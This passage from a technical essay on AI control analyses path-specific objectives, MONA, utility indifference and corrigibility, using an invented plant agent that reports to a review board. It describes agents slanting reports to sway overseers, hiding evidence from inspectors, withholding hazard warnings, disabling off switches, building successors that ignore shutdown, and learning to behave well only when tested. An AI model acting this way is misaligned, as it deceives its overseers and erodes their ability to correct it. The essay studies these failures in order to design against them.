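| Through the overseer's judgement of the same action | Removed if that judgement is delicate | Removed if tampering affects all proposals equally | Counted |

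The last row is MONA's largest departure from the exact objective. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a rater believe an action will turn out well, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer. With the board's scores from the earlier example, a plain report scores 60 + 10 = 70 and a slanted one 55 + 4 = 59. If reading the slanted report adds 20 points to the board's approval of it, its score rises to 79, which is higher than the plain report's. All the behaviours Williams and colleagues observed in one-turn conversations are of this kind.

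Decoupled approval comes closer to the exact objective on this point, because the same mix of overseers judges every proposal. The agent's current policy tends to produce that mix, so the baseline is effectively the agent's own recent behaviour. This is harmless if influence shifts every score equally. Otherwise, if the agent often misleads the board, the board judging its proposals will often be misled.

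Decoupling also works less well for messages than for physical actions. An overseer can judge a proposal to push a block before anyone pushes it, but the board has to read a proposed report to judge it, and reading it may be enough to persuade them. The plant's engineers could instead have an outside rater score the reports, with access to all the readings but no say over the limit. The agent would then have an incentive to persuade the rater, but a rater who can compare each report with the readings is harder to mislead than a board that has only the report.

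## What the agent stops doing for its overseers

The path-specific objective removes the agent's reward for informing its overseers along with its reward for misleading them. This limits the work the agent can do and the help its overseers can expect from it. As before, the plant's figures are invented for illustration.

### A warning that earns nothing

Suppose the plant agent suspects a hazard that the routine readings don't show. Investigating it and writing an accurate warning would lower today's output from 60 units to 55. A board that read the warning would certainly keep the limit at 60.

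| Report | Path-specific score | Real expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 124 | 124 |
| Slanted | 119 | 147 |
| Accurate warning | 119 | 115 |
| Accurate warning that takes no extra time | 124 | 120 |

A message affects the agent's score only through the time it takes, so the warning scores the same as the slanted report. The agent sends the plain report, and the board does not learn about the hazard.

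An agent scored on total output would also withhold the warning, and its incentive to do so would be stronger. It would lose 9 units by sending the warning, 5 from lost working time and 4 because a warned board never relaxes the limit. The path-specific agent loses only the 5 units from working time. If the warning took no time, the agent scored on total output would still lose 4 units by sending it, while the path-specific agent would have no reason to send or suppress it.

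Using a reference policy that reports every hazard does not solve this, because the simulated board then knows about this hazard and keeps the limit at 60 whatever the real agent does. The warning scores 55 + 60 = 115 and the plain report scores 60 + 60 = 120, so the real agent still saves 5 units by staying silent, planning as if the board had been warned when it had not.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify the same gap in an earlier path-specific design called causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent plans both for being ordered to shut down and for not being ordered to, and it ignores its own effect on which happens. It therefore prepares to obey and avoids building helpers that would keep running after a shutdown. But it has no incentive to make sure the person giving the order knows enough to give the right one.

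Carey and Everitt call a person vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it would be better than continuing, given what they know. They prove that causal indifference keeps people in control if, among other conditions, indifferent agents leave them vigilant. In their counterexample, manipulating an operator brings the agent a small gain of its own and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they would have wanted. The agent manipulates the operator and then obeys the order it receives, which gives the operator an expected utility of −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

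An agent's silence matters because people often miss problems that nobody points out. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and for 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check and a comment exposed the problem, they readily noticed it.

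The benefit of an alert may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. But these groups are small, and catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same overall. If the pattern holds for review boards, a single warning won't keep them alert for long, and the plant agent would lose another 5 units with each further warning.

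### Work that consists of changing minds

The objective ignores every effect that passes through the board, so it treats teaching and manipulation alike. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a message is true, whether the board could check it, or whether the board is glad to have read it. The agent sends whichever message takes the least effort, so it is honest only when honesty is easiest, as with readings that the plant records anyway.

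This matters little for an agent whose main job is to run machines, but much more for a tutor. Suppose a tutoring system earns a point for each exercise the student later solves. If the designers treat the student's understanding as delicate, the objective ignores any effect that passes through it. A lesson can only work through such effects, so the system scores the same whether it explains the method well, explains it badly or says nothing.

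Advice has the same structure, since an adviser changes the world only through the person who listens. The signalling game is a small example, in which an agent learned nothing once its opponent's response no longer counted toward its objective.

Drafting rules for review is a harder case because the readers are overseers in the full sense. An assistant that writes safety specifications is useful partly because it can show reviewers a gap in the existing rules. If the reviewers' opinions are delicate, the assistant gets no reward when they adopt a better draft or understand why the old one was dangerous. The designers could reward properties of the draft they can check without the reviewers, such as how many past accidents it would have prevented. This would give the assistant a reason to write a sound rule, but not to explain it to the reviewers.

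### Plans that ignore the board's reaction

The agent also plans badly whenever its actions will provoke its overseers. Suppose the board allows up to 70 units today so that the plant can try a faster but noisier method instead of the usual one, which produces 60. If the board hears the noise, it will cut tomorrow's limit to 40. The agent could hide the noise by running the machines only while the inspectors are away, but this would reduce output by 3 units.

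| Method | Path-specific score | Real expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60 + 64 = 124 | 124 |
| Noisy, in the open | 70 + 64 = 134 | 70 + 40 = 110 |
| Noisy, hidden from the board | 67 + 64 = 131 | 131 |

The path-specific agent chooses the noisy method and runs it in the open, so the board finds out and responds as it sees fit. The plant ends up producing 14 units fewer than it would have with the usual method. An agent scored on total output foresees the cut, so it hides the noise and scores 131. The path-specific agent has no reason to hide the noise, since doing so would lower its score by 3 units with no offsetting gain.

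If the noise is a sign of damage to the machines, it is well worth losing 14 units of output so that the board hears it and reacts. If the noise is only a nuisance, the plant has lost that output over something a considerate manager would have avoided.

The loss can also recur. The next morning the agent starts from the new limit of 40, but it again leaves its effect on the board out of the score, so it never learns to avoid provoking a cut. The board can restrict what the agent does next by tightening its limits, but the prospect of a tighter limit does not deter the agent.

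Designers who foresee the problem can penalize noise in the objective, and any penalty above 10 units makes the usual method score higher than the noisy one. The board can also forbid the noisy method in advance. Both remedies require someone to have thought of noise, whereas an agent that took the board's displeasure into account could also have avoided causing it in ways that no one had listed. MONA, although it reduces performance, would at least let an overseer give the method a low rating before the agent used it.

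Farquhar and colleagues regard their agent's low return as intended, because the reward omits some of what the designers care about. That defence applies to the output the plant agent gives up by not slanting reports. It is less convincing for the noisy method, where the agent loses output because it fails to anticipate a reaction that everyone would have wanted it to respect.

### Overseers who lose attention, skill or authority

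The path-specific agent is also indifferent to its overseers' condition. Suppose the agent could sort the plant's alarms by importance, which would reduce today's output by 2 units but keep the board alert enough to catch faults worth 10 units tomorrow. An agent scored on total output would sort them, unless a tired board were also 70 percentage points more likely to relax the limit. In that case it would gain 28 units from the board's tiredness and lose only 10, so it would leave the alarms unsorted. The path-specific agent leaves them unsorted in both cases, to save the 2 units.

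Many agents already depend on people whose attention is limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both see a core vulnerability in approval fatigue, where people who face constant requests for confirmation begin to approve them without looking.

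*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who reads each of five requests carefully with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request and approves a malicious action by habit. Sending the second reviewer more requests results in less oversight. The paper's results come from a model of fatigue rather than tests on people, but the mechanism fits the plant agent well. The agent has no reason to exhaust the board deliberately, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so if sending every request is easier than choosing among them.

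*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that reviewers may lose the skills they need long before anything visibly fails. Skill seems to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 7 advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the 6 beginners fixed 17%.

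Lost skill also makes an agent harder to switch off. If the plant's engineers forget how to run the machines, shutting down the agent becomes so disruptive that even a vigilant board would keep it running. Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement they call caution, under which people must always be able to shut the agent down without ending up worse off than a neutral level. The path-specific objective gives an agent no reason either to make itself indispensable or to avoid becoming so.

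Other people can also weaken the board. If a contractor forges a certificate that persuades the board to relax the limit, the agent will use the higher limit and gain nothing by reporting the forgery. This falls short of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) as Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015. Under their definition, an AI system should repair broken safety measures or at least tell its programmers about them.

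Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that giving the agent a kinder goal would not reliably fill this gap. An agent that valued people's welfare would have a reason to keep their overseers competent, but the people who can override an agent are usually a small part of the population whose welfare it serves. If nine board members oversee a plant for a town of 90,000, a goal that weights everyone's welfare equally gives the board one ten-thousandth of the total weight. The agent would then do better by its goal if it captured the board, even if capture served the rest of the goal only slightly better. This argument assumes that capture harms only the overseers, which is false if the townspeople are also worse off under a captured board.

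Clark's main exception is an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep them capable even if it is certain of its goal. A path-specific objective removes this reason, the agent's best selfish motive to preserve the board, along with its motive to capture the board. The benefit of a caught mistake reaches the agent's score through the overseers, and the objective ignores effects along that path.

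The institution therefore has to look after its overseers itself. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that reveal whether reviewers are still paying attention. They also recommend that nobody give an approval they benefit from. Most of these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement has already declined. But they should not count towards the agent's score, because an agent rewarded whenever the board caught a planted error could gain by making those errors easy to spot.

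### Paying for honest disclosure

Designers who want warnings can reward them separately, but the reward has to depend on whether the warning is true. A flat bonus of 6 units would raise the accurate warning's score from 119 to 125, just above the plain report's 124, and would do the same for a false alarm that took as long to write.

Suppose an outside inspector checks each warning. The agent gains 10 units for each warning the inspector confirms and loses 10 for each one the inspector rejects. The inspector confirms 90% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. A true warning then earns 9 − 1 = 8 units on average, for a score of 127. A false one loses 6 on average, for a score of 113, so the agent now sends only true warnings.

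This works only while the inspector is hard to fool. If the agent learned to write false warnings that the inspector confirmed 80% of the time, each would earn 6 units and score 125. The agent would again have an incentive to mislead, this time the inspector. The designers could remove that incentive by making the inspector's verdict delicate, but then the payment would no longer depend on what the agent wrote. The agent could also loosen a valve and report it for the full 127, unless the designers exclude hazards the agent caused.

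Warnings about the agent's own conduct are harder to check. Developers have trained models to report their own misbehaviour through a dedicated tool, but *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that these reports depend on models' ability to describe their internal states, which is still unreliable.

### Giving the reports to another system

Another fix leaves the operating agent unchanged and has a separate system write the reports. That system reads the sensors directly and is not rewarded for output. The operating agent has no reason to tamper with the readings to influence the board's opinion, since that opinion does not affect its score.

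The reporting system still needs its own objective. If its designers reward it for how accurately the board predicts the plant's condition, it has a reason to teach the board, but also to steer the board towards questions with easy answers. The system also can't report what only the operating agent has found, such as a crack the agent discovered during an inspection.

Carey and Everitt suggest related aids, including AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and agents trained to describe their plans' consequences. Their guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with certainty, so they expect some existing methods to fall short. An agent could instead maximise its reward under a direct constraint that its overseers stay vigilant. But applying that constraint exactly requires knowing what people truly want, and designers who knew that would need overseers much less.

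More channels also give overseers more to read. The amount of review a system needs can be measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost equal accuracy that needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. Designers could use such measurements to penalize an agent for the attention it uses. With a penalty of 0.1 units per request, the plant agent would lose 30 units for 300 requests and 0.5 for five, so it would give up 2 units to sort them first. But it would also avoid losing 0.1 units by not asking about something dangerous, so people would have to decide which actions always need approval.

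### Protecting only the decision about limits

Designers can also exclude only some of the effects that flow through an overseer. Suppose a faulty valve will reduce tomorrow's output by 12 units unless the board's chair, who also runs the night shift, is told and repairs it. A plain report that omits the valve scores 60 + 52 = 112. If all the chair's beliefs are delicate, a report that warns of the valve scores 55 + 52 = 107, because the score leaves out the repair, and the agent doesn't send the warning. If the designers exclude only the path from those beliefs to the limit, the warning scores 55 + 64 = 119, and the agent sends it.

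The narrower cut lets the agent gain by misinforming the chair about anything except the limit. The agent would exaggerate a warning if that led the chair to drop other work and repair the valve sooner, adding 2 units. It would also warn only about faults that reduce output, so a leak that harmed the neighbours but not the plant would still go unreported. The chair's knowledge is again a recanting witness, which makes the score hard to estimate.

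### Rewarding influence that everyone endorses

The last repair would reward only influence that every version of the person rates at least as good as inaction, as in Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective.

This test lets the version of the board that most needs correcting veto warnings. A board convinced that the plant is safe may regard every warning as a waste of 5 units, so the agent could not send one, even if a better-informed board would have been grateful. The model also lets people judge influence only by its results, and has no direct way to express a wish such as "tell me when I am wrong, even if I object". Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover such wishes, and add that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

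## Whether the objective holds up over time

An objective that scores one decision correctly can still fail when an agent makes thousands of decisions. The baseline may come to depend on the agent's own habits. The agent's later plans may conflict with its earlier ones. It may also build programs or machines that do not have the same objective.

### When the agent's own behaviour is the baseline

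The plant's designers could avoid inventing a default policy by using the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline. The simulated board would then respond as the real board normally does. Taylor and Olah's 2016 formulation does this.

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent's choice appears twice. An action A affects only the channel that the agent should ignore, B, which might be whether a human presses a shutdown button. Another action, A′, affects the outcome, C, in every other way. If the agent draws A from a distribution d and A′ from a distribution d′, its score is

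v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here do(A) means intervening to set A. The agent behaves optimally if d is among the distributions d′ that maximise v_d(d′). An optimum is therefore a fixed point, where the agent does as well as it can given how people respond to an agent that behaves that way.

A fixed point always exists if the agent can randomise among a finite number of actions. A distribution is a best reply to d if no other distribution scores higher against d. Any mixture of two best replies to d is also a best reply, because the score is an average over A′. If d converges to a limit, any limit of the corresponding best replies is a best reply to that limiting d. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that at least one distribution is a best reply to itself. The same theorem can prove that games have equilibria, and the agent is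 in effect playing a game against a copy of itself that controls B.

An agent sometimes has to randomise. Taylor describes a game in which an agent has four options and its utility depends on whether a human presses a button.

| Action | What really happens to the button | Utility with a press | Utility without a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 5 | 0 |
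| Make 10 paperclips | The human presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 0 | 9 |

If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and without a press it would score more by making paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the human presses the button, and with a press it would score more by shutting down. The only optimum is to shut down half the time and make paperclips the other half, for a score of 5. As intended, the agent has no reason to press or destroy the button. But its real utility is 0, because it either shuts down when nobody has asked it to or makes paperclips, which leads the human to press the button.

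A longer version has ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. The human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The utility is the number of paperclips if no one presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps the agent spends shut down.

Stuart Armstrong worked out an optimum in the comments on the post. If p is the probability of a press, an agent that shuts down immediately scores 10p on average. An agent that sets out to make ten paperclips scores 10 if there is no press. If there is a press, it notices after the eighth paperclip and spends the last two steps shut down, scoring 2. Its average score is therefore 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. The two plans score the same when p = 5/9, so the agent sets out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9.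 Either plan scores 50/9, or about 5.6, on average.

In reality, setting out to make ten paperclips always leads to a press after eight, which gives a utility of 2, and shutting down immediately gives 0. The average utility is therefore 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1. Stopping at seven paperclips would give a utility of 7, but it is not an optimum, because an agent that always stopped there would never cause a press, and making ten would then score higher.

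This problem arises when the best action depends on the overseers' response and their response depends on the action. The slanted report doesn't cause it, because the plain report scores higher however the board responds. But suppose ordering the upgrade subtracts 10 units today and adds 30 tomorrow if the limit is relaxed, and the board relaxes the limit only if the agent has not ordered the upgrade.

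| Baseline | How often the agent orders the upgrade | Real expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | Always | 50 + 60 = 110 |
| The agent's own behaviour | Two times in three | About 127 |
| *For comparison: never ordering it* | *Never* | *60 + 100 = 160* |

When the agent's own behaviour is the baseline, it orders the upgrade just often enough to make the chance of a relaxed limit one third. At that chance, the upgrade brings neither a gain nor a loss. The result is better than when the agent plans for a board that hasn't heard of any upgrade, but the plant still loses 33 units.

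### Evidence about what overseers will do

Taylor and Olah's formulation can also make an agent ignore useful evidence. In an example from a reader of the post, the agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple. A human then presses a button if the coin came up heads. Say a paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and any other result is worth nothing.

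The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 1.5. But the score draws the press independently of the actual toss, so a press counts as 50% likely even after tails. A paperclip then scores 1 and a staple 0.5, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1. Likewise, an agent at the plant could read a letter announcing a lower limit and plan as if the letter had never arrived.

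The definition by Farquhar and colleagues avoids this error because the simulated overseers get the same random inputs as the real ones, including the coin. The error can still occur if designers instead use a fresh sample that leaves out something the agent has observed.

In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong instead fixes the chance of each response in advance, using a separate distribution over actions that nobody optimises. This removes the circularity, as a fixed default action does. But a reply to the note points out that the assumed policy may be nothing like the real one. If the assumed policy would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent is sure that nobody will and does not check.

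The discussion then turned to updating these chances after every step, using all the agent's real actions and observations but not the action it is considering. This resembles the way the path-specific objective restarts from the real state before each decision. The objection was that an agent might not want to keep updating, because it treats the press as independent of anything it will do or learn, so by its own calculation later updates will be mistakes. If it could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to freeze its current estimate.

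### Monday's plan and Tuesday's agent

An agent is time-inconsistent if it will later abandon plans it now prefers. Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in agents whose reward function can change. A current-reward-function agent judges the whole future by the reward function it has now. They trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. The agent may have a different reward function later, and it can plan for that in two ways.

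An agent that plans for changes to its reward function predicts that it will later pursue a different goal. It judges those later actions by its current goal, so it has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it avoids the user who would correct it and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it will always act on its current reward function. It gains nothing by protecting that function, so it does not avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it.

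Everitt and colleagues prove that planning for changes to the reward function can create only one instrumental goal, preserving that function, and that ignoring the changes creates none. The first result relies on the same three assumptions as their guarantee for counterfactual reward functions, while the second needs only two of them.

| Assumption about the reward function | What can go wrong without it | Which agents need it |
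|---|---|---|
| It does not directly affect the rest of the world | The agent may change it to convince others that it will cooperate | Both |
| It reveals nothing about how the world works | The agent may change it to learn from the user's reaction | Only those that plan for the change |
| It scores states of the world, not later reward functions | The agent may earn reward directly by keeping or replacing it | Both |

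An agent that plans for changes to its reward function will protect it from accidents, while an agent that ignores them will let people make corrections. The better design depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes or about being unable to correct the agent.

The same choice affects a path-specific agent, because its baseline restarts each morning. Suppose the agent runs the noisy method on Monday and can order the upgrade on Tuesday. Monday's score uses a simulated board that has heard no noise and has a 0.5 chance of relaxing the limit by Wednesday, so the upgrade is worth 5 units. The real board will hear the noise and become nervous, so on Tuesday the agent will decide against the upgrade.

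If Monday's score is calculated by predicting the agent's Tuesday decision from the real board, the agent loses those 5 units unless the board stays calm, so it gives up 3 units to hide the noise. The agent again has an incentive to manage the board, because the board affects its own later decision.

Designers can close this path by making Tuesday's predicted decision depend on the simulated board too, as in Farquhar and colleagues' altered graph. Monday's agent then predicts that it will order the upgrade whatever the real board hears. This prediction is wrong, but it leaves the agent with no incentive to hide the noise.

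### Which learning algorithms plan around their overseers

An agent's training can undo this choice. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions sometimes differ from the ones they carry out, for example because a supervisor steps in. What such an agent learns depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of reaching a new state:

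- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will take the best action available there.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent really carried out, after any intervention.
- **Evolution strategies** do not value states at all. They favour whole policies that earn more reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa does not always converge. When it does, it accounts for interventions at later steps but not for an intervention on the current action. Evolution strategies adapt to both kinds of intervention.

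In one experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. Before any real work, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the policy cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
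|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor aborts the task | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies learned to behave well only when tested. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

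An algorithm that ignores an overseer's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage it does to itself. In two other small worlds, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later moves partly random, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can sometimes separate the two kinds of change by recording the action the agent chose and treating the effect of the whisky as part of the environment. This does not work when the intervention depends on the agent's whole policy, as the supervisor's simulated test does.

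The path-specific agent at the plant therefore needs a learning algorithm that suits its objective. If engineers kept the trained agents with the highest real output, they would favour agents that influenced the board, even if each agent's own score excluded effects through the board. The convergence proofs cover only small problems in which the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. The experiments did not include policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models.

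### Why an indifferent agent need not build indifferent successors

An agent that writes software or rewrites its own code may outlast its original objective. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examine this problem using an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and to build successors only if they also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

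A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If it is too small, the agent will pay to prevent a press. If it is too large, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference, a technique from Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount either way. Let U_N be the normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards a safe shutdown. After an action a, the agent receives U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a) if there is one, where

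f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The agent still shuts down after a press, because by then f(a) is a constant. Before a press, it ranks actions only by E[U_N | no press, a], so it will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

For the same reason, the agent will not accept any loss on its objective to build a successor that obeys the button. Suppose the plant agent writes software to run the machines at night. Making the software respond to the button would take time and lose the agent 1 unit, while machines that kept running during a shutdown would do 1,000 units of harm.

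| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Compensation, f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The compensation cancels the harm, so the agent writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how great the harm.

Utility indifference also rewards "managing the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. If it first builds an arm that presses the button after tails, then no press means the coin landed heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A reader raised the same objection to Armstrong's alternative, using a lottery instead of a coin.

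Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, and a path-specific objective does solve it by setting the button to its baseline value instead of considering only the cases without a press. The coin is then just as likely to land tails with the arm as without it, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

The successor problem remains in a milder form. Suppose the plant agent writes a program to take over its reports. A program that maximises total output will slant them. The agent's score counts the 5 units this wastes but leaves out any gain through the board, so this program scores 119. A program with a path-specific objective would score 124, minus the extra effort of writing it. The agent therefore writes the safer program only if that effort lowers its score by less than 5 units. Because the score counts the output wasted on manipulation but not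 the harm to the board, the agent would have no reason to write the safer program if manipulation took no effort.

### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds indifference into the world model an agent plans with. The agent learns how the real world works, then constructs a planning world that differs from it in chosen ways. It finds the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real one.

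In Holtman's design, people can type a new reward function into a terminal while the agent runs. An agent that planned with the real world's causal structure could make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives an astronomically large reward. Even a 1% chance of seizing the terminal would make it worth fighting for. In Holtman's planning world, today's reward function applies at every later step, so the agent gains nothing by controlling the terminal. Holtman also removes the arrows from later terminal signals to later actions, so the agent ignores future changes to its goal when it plans. When people type in a new function, the real agent switches to planning with it.

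Holtman argues that the agent seeks reward only in the planning world, where its stop button does not stop it. This is a reply to people who argue that a clever enough agent would notice that the button limits its reward and would remove it. Holtman says this argument confuses the two worlds.

However, indirect incentives remain. An agent might threaten people to make them produce paperclips, and its threats would work better if it blocked the stop button first. It might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal nearby.

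Successors are a problem here too. A machine that the agent builds to make more paperclips is unlikely to have a stop button, because the button would not help it make paperclips. Holtman adds a safeguard that halts the agent if its expected utility rises above a ceiling. This might stop the agent before it finishes building the machine, but if the safeguard triggers later, it won't stop the machine. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

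### Giving the agent a reason to pass its limits on

An indifferent agent has no reason to preserve its safeguards, so some researchers give it one. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, already describes the aim as an agent that wants its switch to keep working even when it can modify itself.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the agent's task. One theorem shows that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of a game with an off switch. Another covers agents that create other agents, and shows that the probability of violating any safety goal stays below a bound if the agent has learned each goal accurately enough and plans nearly optimally.

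At the plant, this agent would give up the 1 unit to write software that obeys the shutdown button. But Soares and colleagues had noted a risk with strict priorities. An agent that must put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The approach also gives the agent a stake in its overseers' access to the switch, whereas a path-specific objective would remove that stake.

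Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and not to try to prevent or cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. The paper also lets the requirements vary with the circumstances. A path-specific agent could meet the requirement not to try to prevent a press, but it would have no motive to encourage one.

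The plant's designers can forbid the agent to run any program that has not passed the same checks as the agent itself, so they don't need to rely on the agent's motives here.

### Whether a preference over counterfactuals is coherent

An agent with incoherent preferences might pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the option it started with. If it could modify itself, it might also replace those preferences. The path-specific objective raises this concern because it ranks actions partly by what would have happened under a different action.

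*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) examines such preferences using the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These require that an agent can compare any two options, that its preferences never form a cycle, that mixing each of two options with the same third option never reverses their order, and that small changes in probability do not cause sudden jumps in preference. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it maximised the average of some utility.

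Critics had shown that counterfactual utilities can violate these axioms. In one example from Koch and colleagues, each of three lotteries is equally likely to pay any of three prizes:

- **a:** 2, 4 or 9
- **b:** 1, 6 or 8
- **c:** 3, 5 or 7

Suppose an agent wants only to do better than it would have done with the alternative. If the draws are independent, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

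Koch and colleagues prove that the circle disappears if each option is defined to include what would have happened under the alternatives. Choosing a when b was available then counts as a different option from choosing a when c was available. On this larger set of options, maximising the average of a counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms.

Unlike that defence, a fixed baseline would stop someone from charging the agent for each swap. If the plant's designers compare every action with the same plain report, each action has a single score, so the agent's preferences cannot form a cycle. They could form one if the baseline were whichever other action happened to be available. Even with a fixed baseline, the ranking depends on which one the designers chose.

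Coherent preferences can still look perverse. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil described a counterfactual utility that favours Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of death over a version with a 1/7 chance. It does so because it gives only half as much credit for a life saved by choosing the safer version. Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers could be reasonable for a judge who thinks it worse to cause a new offence by imposing cash bail than to fail to prevent one. In their view, the decision-maker has to choose the utility because the axioms don't determine it. Other statisticians reject counterfactual utilities altogether, partly because no data can show how one person's outcomes under different decisions are related.

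That objection does not apply to additive utilities, sums of terms that each depend on the outcome of one decision. Koch and Imai proved earlier that these are the only counterfactual utilities whose average can always be estimated from data. The score for a slanted report is additive because it adds today's output with a slanted report to tomorrow's output after a plain one. The score for the upgrade is not additive, because the extra 30 units require both the upgrade and a relaxed limit.

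The axioms apply to preferences at one time, so they allow the agent's preferences on Monday to conflict with its preferences on Tuesday. Suppose the upgrade requires a nonrefundable deposit of 2 units on Monday. The agent pays it because the upgrade is worth 5 units if the board hears no noise. It then runs the noisy method, finds the board nervous on Tuesday and cancels the order. The agent loses 2 units each time this happens, and it will keep paying because its score on Monday leaves out the effect of its noise on the board.

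## Stating and checking the property in a verified system

Forbidding an agent to run unchecked programs helps only if the designers can state exactly what requirement a program must meet. In a guaranteed safe AI system, they would write that requirement into the safety specification, and the verifier would have to use the world model to prove that the program meets it. A requirement like "output never exceeds the limit" is easy to specify, but "the agent gains nothing by influencing the board" is harder because it refers to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

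### What a specification can express

Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain requirements that reward functions typically can't express. One kind is a causal counterfactual query, such as whether the board would have kept the limit after a plain report. Another is a hyperproperty, which is defined over several runs of a system together rather than over each run alone. In a well-known example from computer security, changing a secret input must never change what an outsider can see. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret.

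A specification must also be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and then stop optimising. "Have no incentive to influence the board's opinion" qualifies because it is either true or false, unlike "produce as much as possible".

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention conservative rules, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. One such rule forbids any incentive to influence the outside world. Taken literally, it would leave the plant agent with no reason to run the machines. A path-specific rule forbids only an incentive to influence the delicate state, so the agent can still gain by running the plant well.

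### Checking the diagram, the code and the outcome

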